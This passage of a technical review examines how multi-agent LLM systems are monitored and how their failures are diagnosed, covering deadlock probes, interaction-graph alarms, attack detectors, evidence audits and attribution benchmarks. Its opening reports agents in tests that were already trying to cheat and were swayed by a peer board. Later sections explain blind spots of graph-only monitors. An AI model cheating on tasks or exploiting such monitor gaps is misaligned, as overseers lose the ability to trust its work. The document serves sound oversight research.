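Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. Those agents were not a random sample, so the high rate is weaker evidence of influence than it seems. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and most of those that found the board were already trying to cheat. Anderson suggests they may have been easy to sway because the group gave them a justification for what they were already doing.

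Even a perfect interaction graph would show only which messages an agent read before it acted, not what it would have done without them. To find out whether peers' messages affected how often agents misbehaved, researchers would have to run the same agents on the same tasks in a sealed environment, with and without those messages, and compare the results.

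## Detecting failures from the shape of the interaction graph

A monitor can detect some failures without analyzing the content of the agents' work. If it has a record of who is waiting for whom, or of which messages no agent has handled, it can often show that a group is stuck or about to submit an incomplete answer. Engineers first developed such methods for operating systems and later extended them to distributed databases.

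### Following a chain of waits

A wait-for graph has a node for each agent and an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent it is waiting for. A request adds an arrow to both this graph and the interaction graph. The reply then adds another arrow to the interaction graph but removes the one in the wait-for graph. If every agent needs everything it has asked for, a cycle in the wait-for graph is a deadlock.

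A program that has a record of every wait only has to look for cycles to find a deadlock. *Distributed Deadlock Detection* (Chandy, Haas and Misra, 1983) gives a method for systems that have no such program. The waiting agent's software sends a short message, called a probe, to the software of the agent it is waiting for, which may pass it on. Each probe contains three numbers (i, j, k), which identify the agent whose wait started the search, the sender and the receiver. The probe means that agent i is waiting for agent k, directly or through other agents.

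Suppose a planner (agent 1) needs a database schema that a coder (agent 2) has locked. The coder needs a test server that a tester (agent 3) is using, and the tester needs a settings file that the planner has locked.

1. The planner's software sends the probe (1, 1, 2) to the coder's software.
2. The coder is also waiting, so its software records that the planner depends on it and sends (1, 2, 3) to the tester's.
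3. The tester is waiting too, so its software sends (1, 3, 1) to the planner's.

The planner's software has now received a probe from its own search. The planner is therefore waiting for itself, and all three agents are deadlocked. If the tester had been working, its software would have dropped the probe. An agent's software also drops a probe if it has already granted the sender's request or already recorded the same dependency. The second rule keeps probes from circulating forever.

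Chandy and colleagues prove that this method finds every deadlock of this kind and never reports a false one, provided that messages between any two agents arrive in the order sent. The search has to start after the cycle has formed. Sending a probe whenever an agent begins to wait is enough, because the last agent to do so closes the cycle. If 1,000 agents are each waiting for one other agent, a search sends at most 1,000 probes, whereas the snapshot method described earlier could need far more markers.

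### What the software must know about waiting

Probes can only follow waits that some software has recorded. Waits are easy to record in a database, because a program stops at a particular instruction until it gets a lock. An agent built on a language model may ask the tester a question and end its turn without saying whether it needs the answer. It might then do other work, guess the answer or ask somebody else. A designer can give agents a tool for declaring "I am waiting for a reply from the tester", but if an agent only writes "I'll continue once the tests pass", the probe has no arrow to follow.

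The software must also record whether an agent needs all the replies it has asked for or just one. Suppose the planner asks both the tester and a reviewer a question and needs only one answer. The tester is waiting for the planner, but the reviewer is still working. The planner and tester form a cycle, but they are not deadlocked because the reviewer may answer. For waits like this, a deadlock requires a group of idle agents waiting only for one another, with no messages in transit between them. Chandy and colleagues give a separate method for finding such groups. This method is needed when agents send requests to "whoever is free", because checking only for cycles would give false alarms.

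Neither method finds a livelock. If the reviewer is stuck in an endless loop, the planner will wait forever, but no general method can decide whether a running program will ever finish. Chandy and colleagues therefore don't count the planner's wait as a deadlock.

### A graph that includes the messages

The Dynamic Interaction Graph (DIG), developed by Yang and colleagues, records what each agent does with each message it receives. It doesn't require agents to say whom they are waiting for.

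DIG has two kinds of node. An activation node represents one stretch of work by one agent, with its start and end times. An event node represents one message or task, with the times when an agent created it and others received it. An arrow runs from an activation to each event it produced, and from an event to each activation it triggered. A path through the graph shows how a piece of work passed from agent to agent.

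At each activation, the agent chooses what to do with the events waiting for it:

- **Respond:** act on an event and produce a new event or call a tool.
- **Wait:** leave it for later.
- **Reroute:** forward it to another agent.
- **Discard:** drop it.
- **Submit:** respond with the group's final answer, which ends the run.

The prompt tells agents to state these choices in a fixed format, so the software can update the graph without interpreting any text. This makes the graph only as accurate as the agents' statements. An agent that marks a report as used but ignores its contents produces the same graph as one that reads it carefully.

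### Seven patterns and their repairs

Yang and colleagues define seven patterns that suggest trouble. They regard the first four as failures and the last three as warnings.

| Pattern | When the software detects it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Early termination | An agent submits an answer while some unfinished work has no path to it | Return the answer to the agent with a list of the unfinished work |
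| Missing termination | No work is left, but nobody submits an answer within a time limit | Add a note that all the work is done |
| Orphaned event | An event has had no recipient for too long | Return it to the agent that created it |
| Deadlock | Work remains, but no agent has been active for too long | Send a new event to every agent |
| Excessive rerouting | Agents keep forwarding an event and nobody acts on it | Add a note about the forwarding |
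| Cross-lineage aggregation | An agent receives events that don't stem from a common earlier activation | Add each event's ancestry |
| Repeated subproblem solving | Two activations produce results from the same earlier event | Add a note on which part may be a repeat |

DIG's deadlock rule detects when a whole group of agents has stopped. If two agents in a team of twenty block each other, the rule finds nothing until the other eighteen have also stopped, whereas a probe would find the cycle while those eighteen were still working. But the rule also catches groups that stop for other reasons, such as a lost message.

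The seven rules don't depend on what the task is about, so they are easy to reuse, but some will give false alarms on tasks where unfinished or repeated work is fine. For example, when several agents search for the cause of a bug and one finds it, the other searches no longer matter, but submitting the answer before the others finish would set off the early-termination alarm. Two agents checking the same calculation would set off the repeated-work warning, even if someone had asked for a second opinion.

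### One run up to the alarm

Suppose three agents have to count how often each number occurs in a list of 3,000 items, and each can process 1,000 items at a time. Agent A receives the task and divides it into three parts.

| Step | Agent | Event it receives | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | The task | Creates part 1 for itself, part 2 for B and part 3 for C |
| 2 | B | Part 2 | Counts it and sends result 2 to A |
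| 3 | C | Part 3 | Chooses to wait |
| 4 | A | Part 1 | Counts it and keeps result 1 |
| 5 | A | Results 1 and 2 | Merges them |
| 6 | A | The merged result | Submits it as the final answer |

When A submits the answer, the software holds it back and searches the graph for unfinished work. Part 1 has a path to the answer through result 1 and the merged result, and part 2 has one through result 2. Part 3 has no such path because C never acted on it. The software therefore reports early termination and returns the answer to A with a note that part 3 is unfinished. A can then ask C for the result or count the items itself.

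Without the alarm, the group would have submitted counts for 2,000 of the 3,000 items. C was allowed to wait, and A correctly merged everything it had received. Whether this is an emergent failure depends on whether A's instructions required it to check that all three parts had come back.

### Experiments with four to twenty agents

Yang and colleagues tested DIG on two artificial tasks. The first was a counting task like the one above, and agents could process its parts in any order. The second imitated a research project, and agents had to finish one stage before starting the next. Agents could divide, process and merge pieces of work, but no agent could process a piece above a fixed size.

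The error is the share of the work missing from the final answer plus any excess from work counted twice. An answer that covers two-thirds of the items, as in the example, has an error of 0.333. Each setting had ten runs with repairs and ten without.

The table shows the results for the counting task, with standard deviations. For each team, the smaller load equals the agents' combined capacity and the larger is twice that. The p-values come from one-sided tests of whether DIG reduced the error.

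| Team | Load | Error without repairs | Error with repairs | Change in mean run time | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 equal agents | 4,000 | 0.083 ± 0.118 | 0.025 ± 0.075 | −18% | 0.124 |
| 4 equal agents | 8,000 | 0.688 ± 0.084 | 0.588 ± 0.138 | +41% | 0.037 |
| 6 equal agents | 6,000 | 0.100 ± 0.249 | 0.017 ± 0.050 | +13% | 0.271 |
| 6 equal agents | 12,000 | 0.850 ± 0.033 | 0.775 ± 0.065 | +2% | 0.004 |
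| 4 unequal agents | 1,111 | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.001 ± 0.003 | +6% | 0.864 |
| 4 unequal agents | 2,222 | 0.735 ± 0.266 | 0.533 ± 0.357 | +30% | 0.038 |
| 6 unequal agents | 111,111 | 0.100 ± 0.268 | 0.092 ± 0.209 | +38% | 0.867 |
| 6 unequal agents | 222,222 | 0.847 ± 0.279 | 0.568 ± 0.372 | +35% | 0.061 |

The most striking improvement, an 83% reduction from 0.100 to 0.017 for six equal agents at load 6,000, could easily be due to chance. The means and spreads are consistent with nine perfect runs with repairs and one that missed a sixth of the work, against eight perfect runs without repairs, one that missed a sixth, and one that missed five-sixths. If so, a single bad run would account for most of the difference.

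The evidence that repairs help is better at load 12,000, although the error fell only from 0.850 to 0.775 and the answers were still very poor. Of the study's ten settings, this is the only one where the reduction would pass a standard correction for ten tests. If all of the error came from missing work, the six agents covered 2,700 items with repairs and 1,800 without, both less than half of what similar teams managed at load 6,000.

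On the research task, repairs reduced the error from 0.50 to 0.28 for four equal agents (p = 0.066) and by 18%, to 0.45, for unequal ones (p = 0.096). The equal agents' runs typically took longer with repairs, based on a test that compares the ranks of run times. Their mean run time still fell by 28%, probably because one or two very slow runs raised the average without repairs. The standard deviation of the times without repairs was larger than their mean.

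#### Why the repaired runs had more failures

In seven of the ten settings, the software detected significantly more failures when it also made repairs. With six equal agents and a load of 12,000, the average rose from 3.5 to 8.8 per run. Without repairs, a run ends when an agent submits an incomplete answer, but the repairing software returns the answer and the agents continue. They then have time to repeat work, forward tasks too often or submit too early again, so the higher count doesn't mean that the repairs made them work worse.

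The number of alarms is therefore a poor measure of how well a group works. Yang and colleagues conclude that DIG reliably exposes structural failures but that its repairs don't always resolve them.

#### The language-model judge and the large team

Yang and colleagues also had a language model look for the same seven patterns and suggest repairs. They report that its interventions were often late or poorly targeted and that agents spent more time waiting and forwarding tasks. They illustrate this with the record of one run but give no error rates, so the size of the difference is unknown.

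The comparison was also narrow. The judge could read only the log of the graph, not the task or the agents' reasoning, and it ran only once every few activations, while the DIG rules ran whenever an agent produced an event. The comparison therefore shows little about a judge that reads the agents' messages. Such a judge might notice that two agents had used incompatible definitions, which rules about the graph's shape cannot detect.

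In a demonstration with twenty agents and a load of 100,000, the group without repairs produced no answer within 120 seconds. With repairs, it gave a valid answer within 70 seconds, using 92 calls. The software detected sixteen problems during that run, including eight cases of repeated work and four attempts to submit too early. This suggests that the method can work in larger groups, but one example doesn't show how often it does.

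### A theorem that assumes most of its conclusion

Yang and colleagues prove that any diagnosis of a group's behaviour reduces to an inference from the graph, as long as the diagnosis depends only on observable interactions. They define this condition to mean that the diagnosis is the same for any two runs with the same graph. Let D be such a diagnosis, and let G(r) be the graph of run r. The theorem says that there is a function F such that

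D(r) = F(G(r)) for every run r.

To prove this, define F for a given graph as D's verdict on any run with that graph. The choice of run doesn't matter, because D gives the same verdict on all of them.

This is correct, but it is equally true of any other summary of a run. For example, a diagnosis that depends only on the number of messages can be worked out from the number of messages. The theorem doesn't show that useful diagnoses meet the condition, how to find F, or whether the seven patterns come close to it.

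Many failures don't meet the condition. Two graphs count as the same if their nodes, arrows and labels match, even if the messages differ. Suppose five service agents each pay a customer $8 in one run and $9 in another, with the same sequence of events. The totals are $40 and $45, so only the second run breaks a $40 cap. Both runs have the same graph, so a diagnosis that uses only the graph must be wrong about one of them. The comparison also leaves out which agent did what, so a run in which a coder approves their own code can have the same graph as one in which a colleague approves it.

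The name "observable interactions" is misleadingly broad for this condition, because anyone with the trace can also observe the payments and the names. In a related result, *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) proves that a monitor that sees only an unlabelled graph can't always tell whether each task went to a suitable agent.

DIG can still detect some failures that begin with the content of a message, because the content affects what agents do next. In the earlier test server example, the two runs had the same messages at the same times, but in the second the reply said that the server wasn't free. Agent A ran its test in the first run and did nothing in the second. The DIG graphs would be the same up to the reply and different afterwards, so the deadlock rule could flag the second run once its time limit had passed. The broken cap may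 have no such effect.

### Time limits and a checkpoint for every message

The rules for deadlocks, orphaned events and missing termination each need a time limit. DIG's own clock can't supply it because the clock advances only when something happens, and nothing happens during a deadlock. An engineer therefore has to choose the limit in seconds or minutes. Yang and colleagues describe it only as "a reasonable time window".

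The right limit depends on the work. If agents normally answer within seconds, a silence of five minutes probably means that they are stuck, but they may also be waiting for a test that takes twenty minutes. A five-minute limit would then raise a false alarm and send a new event to every agent. In a team of 1,000, this would wake all of them, and some might repeat work that others had already done. A limit of an hour would avoid this but leave a stuck team idle for an hour. False alarms were also a problem for the progress detectors described earlier.

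DIG holds back every new event while it checks the graph, so all communication has to pass through one program. With many agents, that program could cause the kind of delay it is meant to detect. Suppose it does one check at a time and each takes a twentieth of a second, so it can handle 20 events a second. If 1,000 agents each produce one event every 40 seconds, 25 events arrive each second, and after an hour 18,000 are waiting.

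An operator could check final answers before delivering them and other events afterward. This would still stop an incomplete answer, although notes about repeated work would arrive later. Agents with different owners pose a harder problem because their messages may not all pass through a shared program. Probes don't need such a program, but the owners would have to agree on how to send them.

### Detectors that learn from examples

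Researchers can train a program to recognise abnormal behaviour in the graph instead of writing rules to detect it. Most early versions for language-model agents come from security research and are meant to detect an agent that an attacker has taken over.

*SentinelAgent* (2025) starts with a static graph drawn from the agents' roles, tasks and tools. It then monitors the run for paths an attack might take and updates its collection of known attack patterns. *GUARDIAN* (2025) uses a graph that changes over time, with a node for each agent at each step. It converts each agent's text into a list of numbers and looks for changes that suggest a false claim is spreading. A defence by Wu and colleagues (2025) evaluates the nodes of the graph to protect a group against corrupted agents. Yang and colleagues group this defence with methods that usually depend on a fixed arrangement of agents and trace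 failures to individual agents or to the final result.

Newer work keeps much of this approach. *SAIGuard* (2026) defends against harmful agents, and its evaluation compares it with six other detectors of abnormal agents. *AgentTether* (2026) differs more, because it learns what normal runs look like and needs no examples of failure. Its graph links consecutive steps, as well as steps that use the same file or produce the same error. But its diagnosis starts from a finished run that failed, so it explains a failure after someone has noticed it.

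#### Testing attack detectors on ordinary mistakes

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how well such detectors perform when nobody is attacking. In the first, *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026), groups of agents solved puzzles in imaginary escape rooms. Each step had a known correct answer, so a program could label every mistake. *MAADBench* tested 25 detectors on 17,180 steps, about a fifth of which were wrong. Each detector's score is the chance that it rates a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one.

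| Detector | Uses the interaction graph? | Examples used in training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | No | None | 0.494 |
| BlindGuard | Yes | Correct steps and artificially altered copies | 0.415 |
| DOMINANT | Yes | Correct steps only | 0.702 |
| G-Safeguard | Yes | Correct and wrong steps | 0.834 |
| Random forest | No | Correct and wrong steps | 0.863 |
| XGBoost | No | Correct and wrong steps | 0.878 |

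BlindGuard and G-Safeguard were both designed to protect groups of agents from attacks. G-Safeguard adapted well to detecting ordinary mistakes when it had labelled examples, while BlindGuard did worse than random scoring. The two best detectors used only the agents' text and figures such as response times and token counts, without the graph. Labelled examples evidently mattered more than the graph did.

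The best scores may be too high because the researchers split the data by step, so a detector could be trained on some steps of a run and tested on others from the same run. On average, detectors caught 29% of the first mistakes in a chain and 47% of those in the middle, so an alarm often came after an error had begun to spread.

The second benchmark, *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), includes a test of whether detectors can identify failed runs. On coding runs, an adapted GUARDIAN scored 0.767, and a standard detector that used only the run's size and event counts scored 0.765. Given labelled examples, an adapted G-Safeguard averaged 0.824, and a simple model with hand-made features averaged 0.819. Both differences could be due to chance.

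This fits GRADE's finding that a run's size explains much of what its graph seems to predict. It isn't a full test of the original detectors, because the adaptation of GUARDIAN left out two of its components. The runs also record agents working alone, so there was little collaboration for a graph to capture.

#### Whether the shape predicts the kind of failure

The shape of a group's interaction graph might still indicate which failures to look for. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 851 traces from three frameworks and found a strong association between topology and type of failure. For example, information got lost along the way more often in chains. But each framework had only one topology, so differences in prompts or agents could have caused the association.

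Liu and colleagues then gave a small model, GPT-mini, each trace's topology, the usual failure rates for that topology and a short description of its typical problems. GPT-mini's diagnostic score (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.173 to 0.350. A larger model improved only from 0.372 to 0.399. These gains may come partly from the failure rates, which in this data are effectively failure rates for each framework.

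A separate program trained on features of the graph and the trace scored 0.490 on frameworks it had seen in training and 0.226 on a new one, where it mostly predicted the two most common failures in its training data. This suggests it could also do poorly on groups that organise themselves, since their structure may be unlike anything in that data.

Liu and colleagues estimate that their method costs about 6% as much as using the larger model for every diagnosis. The estimate assumes that the software has to work out a fixed system's topology only once. If agents choose their links, the software has to do this again for every run, and a group that starts as a star may be a mesh by the end.

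### Looking for a bad agent when there is none

A detector trained to find bad agents learns from examples of agents labelled good or bad. In an emergent failure, every agent meets its local requirements, so the correct label for each is "good". A detector that labelled every agent correctly would therefore raise no alarm, and one that did raise an alarm would be flagging a healthy agent.

Detectors that look for unusual behaviour could in principle do better, since they don't need a culprit, but emergent failures often consist of ordinary steps. The service agents that together broke the compensation cap each made an ordinary payment. When five dining philosophers all pick up their left fork, they all behave the same way, so a detector that compares each agent with its neighbours would find nothing unusual.

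Such a detector can flag the wrong agent. Suppose nine agents favour one of two job candidates because of facts they all share, and a tenth has a decisive fact in favour of the other. The tenth agent is the unusual one, and if the software responds by cutting it off, the group loses the fact it needed.

Researchers could train a detector on whole runs instead, labelling each as sound or failed without blaming any agent. *CatchBench* does this for single-agent runs. For emergent failures, the training data would need many pairs of runs in which every agent was healthy but only one run met the group's requirement. None of the collections above labels its runs this way. Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, for example, count an anomaly only when an agent gets a step wrong.

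Even with such data, a detector would need information that the graph's shape doesn't contain. The auditing agent that Ma and colleagues used in their simulated company builds an interaction graph of agents, tools and documents, then reads the messages and payments along the graph's links and compares them with the company's policies. The graph helps the agent find where the payments meet, but it gets the $40 limit from the handbook.

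## Checking the work and finding the cause

A group of agents can answer every message and finish every task, yet deliver work that nobody properly checked. To catch this, a monitor needs a record of the work and the evidence for it, as well as who contacted whom. The same record helps developers find the cause of a failed run, although it may not be a single agent or step.

### One shape, two verdicts

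In a sound run, a lead might ask a coder to speed up a login page. The coder writes version 2 and passes it to a tester, who runs the tests and tells the lead they all passed. The lead then marks the task as done.

In a faulty run, the same things happen in the same order, but the tester opens the wrong folder and tests version 1. Nothing supports the claim that version 2 passed its tests, even if version 2 works. The two runs have the same interaction graph and identical messages.

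*Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* proves that no monitor can tell a sound run from a faulty one if their graphs have the same shape and the monitor sees only that shape, without names, times or labels. Such a monitor must give both runs the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. Randomizing the verdict doesn't help, because the monitor would have to approve the shape with probability 1 to always be right about the sound run and with probability 0 to always be right about the faulty one.

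The proof applies only where such a pair of runs exists, and only to a graph stripped of all labels. A monitor can do much better with a fuller record. In the paper's experiments, a monitor with a labelled record of actions and their results detected unsupported work with an F1 score of 0.81 in simulated runs and 0.95 in runs with a language model. (F1 combines missed defects and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) The monitor scored 0 at detecting tasks that had gone to the wrong agent, because it had no information about what each agent was good at.

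### A record of work and evidence

The paper's proposed remedy, iCORE, keeps three linked records:

- **The cooperation graph** has a node for each action and each thing an action produced, such as a message, a file or a test result. Its arrows show which actions produced, used or checked which things.
- **The obligation graph** has a node for each piece of work, with its status, the agent responsible and the other work it depends on. Agents can add pieces as they discover them.
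- **The audit map** links each change in the work to the action that caused it and to a certificate. The certificate states a claim, the evidence for it and who issued it.

In the sound run, the login task might go through these stages:

| Status | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The lead lists the task, but the coder can't open the code yet | The user's request |
| Ready | The coder gets access and the lead assigns the task | The access record and the coder's results on similar tasks |
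| Closed | The coder finishes version 2 | The file, with its version number |
| Submitted | The coder sends version 2 to the tester | The message and the version number |
| Accepted | The tester reports that the tests passed | A test result for version 2 |

In the faulty run, the test result is for version 1. The software compares the version numbers, finds a mismatch and leaves the task marked as submitted. If the coder changes the page again after acceptance, the old certificate no longer counts and somebody has to test version 3. A task can also be blocked, rejected or invalid.

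A state of the group is work-sound if every current claim about the work that could affect a decision is supported by valid evidence, in a finite chain that leads back to the original input. If the group starts in a work-sound state and the software records only changes that have valid evidence, every later state is also work-sound, because no change can introduce an unsupported claim. However, a work-sound state can still contain errors, because a test that misses a bug produces a valid certificate for a broken page.

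Assignment stability concerns who does the work. Let v(m, q) be the value, from 0 to 1, that agent m would contribute to task q, for example its estimated chance of success. If agent a has the task, the assignment is stable when

v(m, q) − v(a, q) ≤ ε for every available agent m.

The experiments used ε = 0.05. If the coder has a value of 0.80 and the best alternative has 0.84, the assignment is stable. If the alternative has 0.90, the software recommends a change.

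iCORE's quality score is the average of the share of work that has proper evidence and the share with a stable assignment. With four equally important tasks, of which three have evidence and two have stable assignments, it is (0.75 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.625.

A program called iCORE-Audit checks each proposed change before recording it. It intervenes when evidence is missing, a better agent is available or work has stalled. It first locks the list of affected tasks, so an agent can't raise the score by deleting a difficult one. It then requests a repair from a designated agent and checks that too.

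### Audited groups against observed ones

iCORE's developers compared these audits with passive observation, in which the software kept the same three records but never stepped in. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| Measure | Simulated runs: observed / audited | Language-model runs: observed / audited |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality score during the run | 0.684 / 0.799 | 0.586 / 0.850 |
| Share of required work correct at the end | 0.638 / 0.789 | 0.356 / 0.667 |

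Quality rose by 11.5 percentage points and final performance by 15.1 in simulated runs, compared with 26.4 and 31.0 points in language-model runs. The gains in final performance are more informative because iCORE-Audit blocks any repair that would lower the quality score.

Passive observation is also a weak baseline. Observed groups scored exactly the same as groups with no monitor, since nobody acted on the records. Other monitors that did intervene led to scores of at most 0.671 in the simulated runs and 0.495 in the language-model runs. The audits improved final performance over these scores by about 12 and 17 points, respectively, which is still a substantial gain.

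The tasks were small, such as having three agents solve four parts of a problem whose answers add up to 10, or share out jobs in maths, search, coding and review. A small neural network chose the agents' actions in the 540 simulated runs. In the other 108, which covered three of the six tasks, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a tiny model by late-2026 standards, chose them. It picked each action from a list with the answers and evidence forms already filled in. In many runs the developers also inserted faults, such as removing evidence or giving a task to the least suitable agent. The results therefore show that audits can correct known kinds of fault in a group's process, but they don't show that audits can judge work the agents have invented themselves.

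A further test showed that final performance depends on accurate checks. When the checking program accepted wrong results 65% of the time, the audited groups' final performance fell from 1.000 to 0.704, although their quality score barely changed, from 0.818 to 0.812.

The audits added little overhead. They raised the average time of a language-model run from 2.7 to 3.1 seconds and the number of model calls from 14.7 to 18.2, while calls to the checking program fell from 8.2 to 4.3. These figures leave out the work of preparing iCORE for a new task, which probably takes more effort than running the audits.

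### What somebody must declare in advance

Before the run, a developer has to list the agents, the kinds of action and result to record, and the operations that can change a task's status. The developer must also define what counts as valid evidence, how to estimate each agent's value for each kind of work, and when the whole job is finished.

None of this requires knowing the parts of the task or the links between agents, so in that respect iCORE suits self-organising groups much better than a static dependency graph does. It would suit the 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem well, because their work consisted of mathematical statements and Lean could check whether a proof was valid.

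iCORE would be a poor fit for the agents in the AI Village that planned a public showcase. A program can check that somebody has booked a room, but not that guests will enjoy the event. The developers acknowledge that for such tasks, iCORE can expose unsupported steps but can't certify the quality of the rest. iCORE also relies on a fixed list of agents, so a group that creates agents as it works would need a rule for admitting them. The method assumes that the agents cooperate fully, which may not be true when they have different owners.

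Even a well-defined task needs the right rules. Suppose iCORE had monitored the service agents that together broke a $40 compensation cap. Each payment would have had a valid record, so the software would not have flagged the breach unless a developer had included the cap in its checks. A practical compromise might be to require evidence only for the claims that would do the most damage if false, such as "the tests passed" or "this customer has had no refund".

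### Naming the agent and the step

When a run fails, developers need to find out why. The benchmark Who&When made this a standard test in 2025, in which a model reads the log of a failed run and names the responsible agent and the decisive step. Shah reports in *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) that the best early method found the right step in only about 14% of cases. *AgenTracer* later trained a small model on failures produced by replaying runs and inserting faults. On Who&When, this model outperformed much larger general models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, by up to 18.18%. Newer models have since been released, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones.

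Part of the problem is that Who&When accepts only one answer per log, so it can mark a reasonable diagnosis as wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently annotated 289 logs disagreed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst who expects the agents to search the web first will blame a different step from one who thinks it is fine to start by writing code. The paper attributes the low scores largely to the single-answer design and not to the models. It recommends ranking steps by how many experts blame them, so that developers start with the ones everybody agrees on.

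*Who&When Pro* avoids disputed labels by creating its own failures. It replays a successful run exactly up to some point and then inserts an error, which gives 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. Because each failure has a single inserted cause, the benchmark can't measure how well a model diagnoses a failure in which every agent did its part acceptably.

### Diagnosis with the topology

*Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, a study of 851 traces by Liu and colleagues, examines which type of failure occurred rather than which agent caused it. In one trace, agents were building a file-transfer tool. A reviewer asked for support for interrupted transfers and a check for incomplete files. The tester instead added tests for an unrelated function that squares a number, and these passed the next review. The last exchange makes sense by itself because the tests worked and were approved. A reader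 can recognize the failure only by knowing that the tester had access to the reviewer's request and should have acted on it.

Logs often don't state who had access to what, so the software first has to work out the topology:

1. It replaces the agents' names with neutral labels and selects about 4,000 tokens of text that seem to show contact between agents.
2. A language model lists up to 24 relations, such as one agent directing another or reading from a shared pool, and cites a passage for each.
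3. A program removes relations that the cited passages don't support and adds reads from a shared pool that the model missed.
4. A model call classifies the structure as a chain, a centralised group, a decentralised group or a shared message pool. Fixed rules settle the final label.

This gave the right label for 93.8% of the 851 traces. But each framework in that collection has its own log style, which may reveal the topology. When Liu and colleagues built all four structures in a single framework, accuracy fell to 76.5% overall and 56.9% for shared pools. That test used a different model, but a rerun on 40 traces with the original model gave 77.5%, so the change of model doesn't explain the drop.

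Some failures were more frequent in each topology than in the collection as a whole:

| Topology | Failures that were more frequent |
|---|---|
| Chain | Agents withheld information or ignored what others sent |
| Centralised | Nobody verified the result properly |
| Shared message pool | Agents departed from the specification, contradicted earlier work or acted against their own reasoning |
| Decentralised | Agents strayed from their roles |

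The last row comes from additional traces, most of them with inserted faults, so it partly reflects which faults Liu and colleagues chose to insert.

GPT-mini's diagnostic score was almost the same with the topology the software inferred (0.346) as with the correct one (0.350), so the software's mistakes did little harm. Information about the topology had doubled the score on the 851 traces, but it raised the score only from 0.304 to 0.321 on a separate collection of runs with inserted faults, which covered other frameworks. This supports the suspicion that much of the gain on the 851 traces came from knowing how often each framework fails in each way.

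### Would changing this step have prevented the failure?

Most methods for finding the decisive step rely on a counterfactual test. For a failed run τ, *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines K(τ) as the set of steps t for which the run would succeed if only step t were corrected and the agents then continued as usual. It defines the decisive step as the earliest step in K(τ).

K(τ) often contains several steps. In the earlier example of the outdated limit on a payment service, the team would not have released the faulty program if the research agent, coder, tester or reviewer had looked up the current limit. The test therefore selects all four, and taking the earliest step attributes the failure to the research agent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same rule and treats it as a convention of the benchmarks. The convention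 produces a single answer, but the team might gain more from improving the reviewer, which could also catch other agents' mistakes.

The rule is even more arbitrary for a deadlock. A deadlock occurs if agent A locks the database schema, B locks the test server a minute later, and each then needs the other's resource. Either agent could have prevented it by waiting to take its lock, but under the rule A is at fault because it took its lock first.

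#### When no single change would have helped

K(τ) can also be empty. In the recorded run that broke the compensation cap, the agents paid $15, $20, $5, $10 and $15, for a total of $65 against a cap of $40. If the other agents had paid the same amounts regardless, no single refusal could have kept the total within the cap, because cancelling even the largest payment would have left $45. Under the same assumption, two refusals would have been enough if the cancelled payments added up to at least $25. Seven of the ten possible pairs do, including the last two payments.

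*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the failure step differently, as the earliest point after which every possible continuation fails. Assuming that the agents can't take a payment back, that point is the $10 payment that raised the total from $40 to $50. Yet removing only that payment would not have prevented the failure, because the final agent's $15 would still have broken the cap. Both definitions describe the run correctly, but this one attributes the failure to the billing agent, while the other doesn't attribute it to any agent.

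The result also depends on which corrections the test allows. If the billing agent had refused to pay and also written "this customer has reached the cap" in the ledger, the final agent might have refused too. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries several replacements for each step and counts the step as responsible if any of them makes the run succeed. Trying more replacements can therefore find more steps responsible, including steps where an agent did nothing wrong but could have prevented the failure by doing something exceptional.

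#### Dividing the responsibility

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides responsibility among several steps. The five payments can be added up in 120 different orders, and in each order one payment takes the total past $40. The $20 payment does so in 36 orders, the $10 payment and each of the $15 payments in 26, and the $5 payment in 6. The $20 payment therefore has 30% of the responsibility, the $10 payment and each of the $15 payments about 22%, and the $5 payment 5%.

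Shah applies this idea to steps in an agent's run. Suppose a failure occurs only if two steps both go wrong. Correcting either step while keeping the other's error prevents the failure, so each step seems fully responsible and the effects add up to 200%. If the software instead reruns the other step, that step usually goes right, so neither error seems to matter. The Shapley value gives each step half. In a small artificial model where the right answers were known, Shah's program estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45, against a true total of 0.91. Shah has not validated the method on real failures, and it needs many reruns because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of steps.

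Such shares measure how much each action contributed to a failure but don't show what to repair. The first $15 payment has the same share as the $10 payment that broke the cap, though few people would call it a mistake. *ASCon* (2026) instead returns a list of faulty agents with their steps and types of failure. This suits a run in which several agents made mistakes, but in an emergent failure no agent is faulty, so the correct list is empty.

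### Running the test instead of imagining it

Many methods define a cause by the counterfactual test but never run the test. *Who Broke the System?*, for example, has a model estimate from the log what would have happened, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They argue that anyone who attributes a failure to something earlier in the run should restore the run to that point, change only that thing and let the agents continue.

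*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) did this for 62 failures by single agents working in the simulated back office of an online shop. A model read the whole failed run and proposed a replacement for one of the agent's actions. The software restored the shop's records to the moment before that action and inserted the replacement, and the original agent continued from there in five separate runs. As a control, the software did the same with the agent's original action. The effect of the repair is the difference in success rate between the runs with the replacement and the control runs.

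Grok 4.7, the best of 13 models, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, although none of the differences between models was statistically clear. All the models left the same five of the 62 failures unrepaired. Some of these may have needed more than one change, or the models may have missed the right one.

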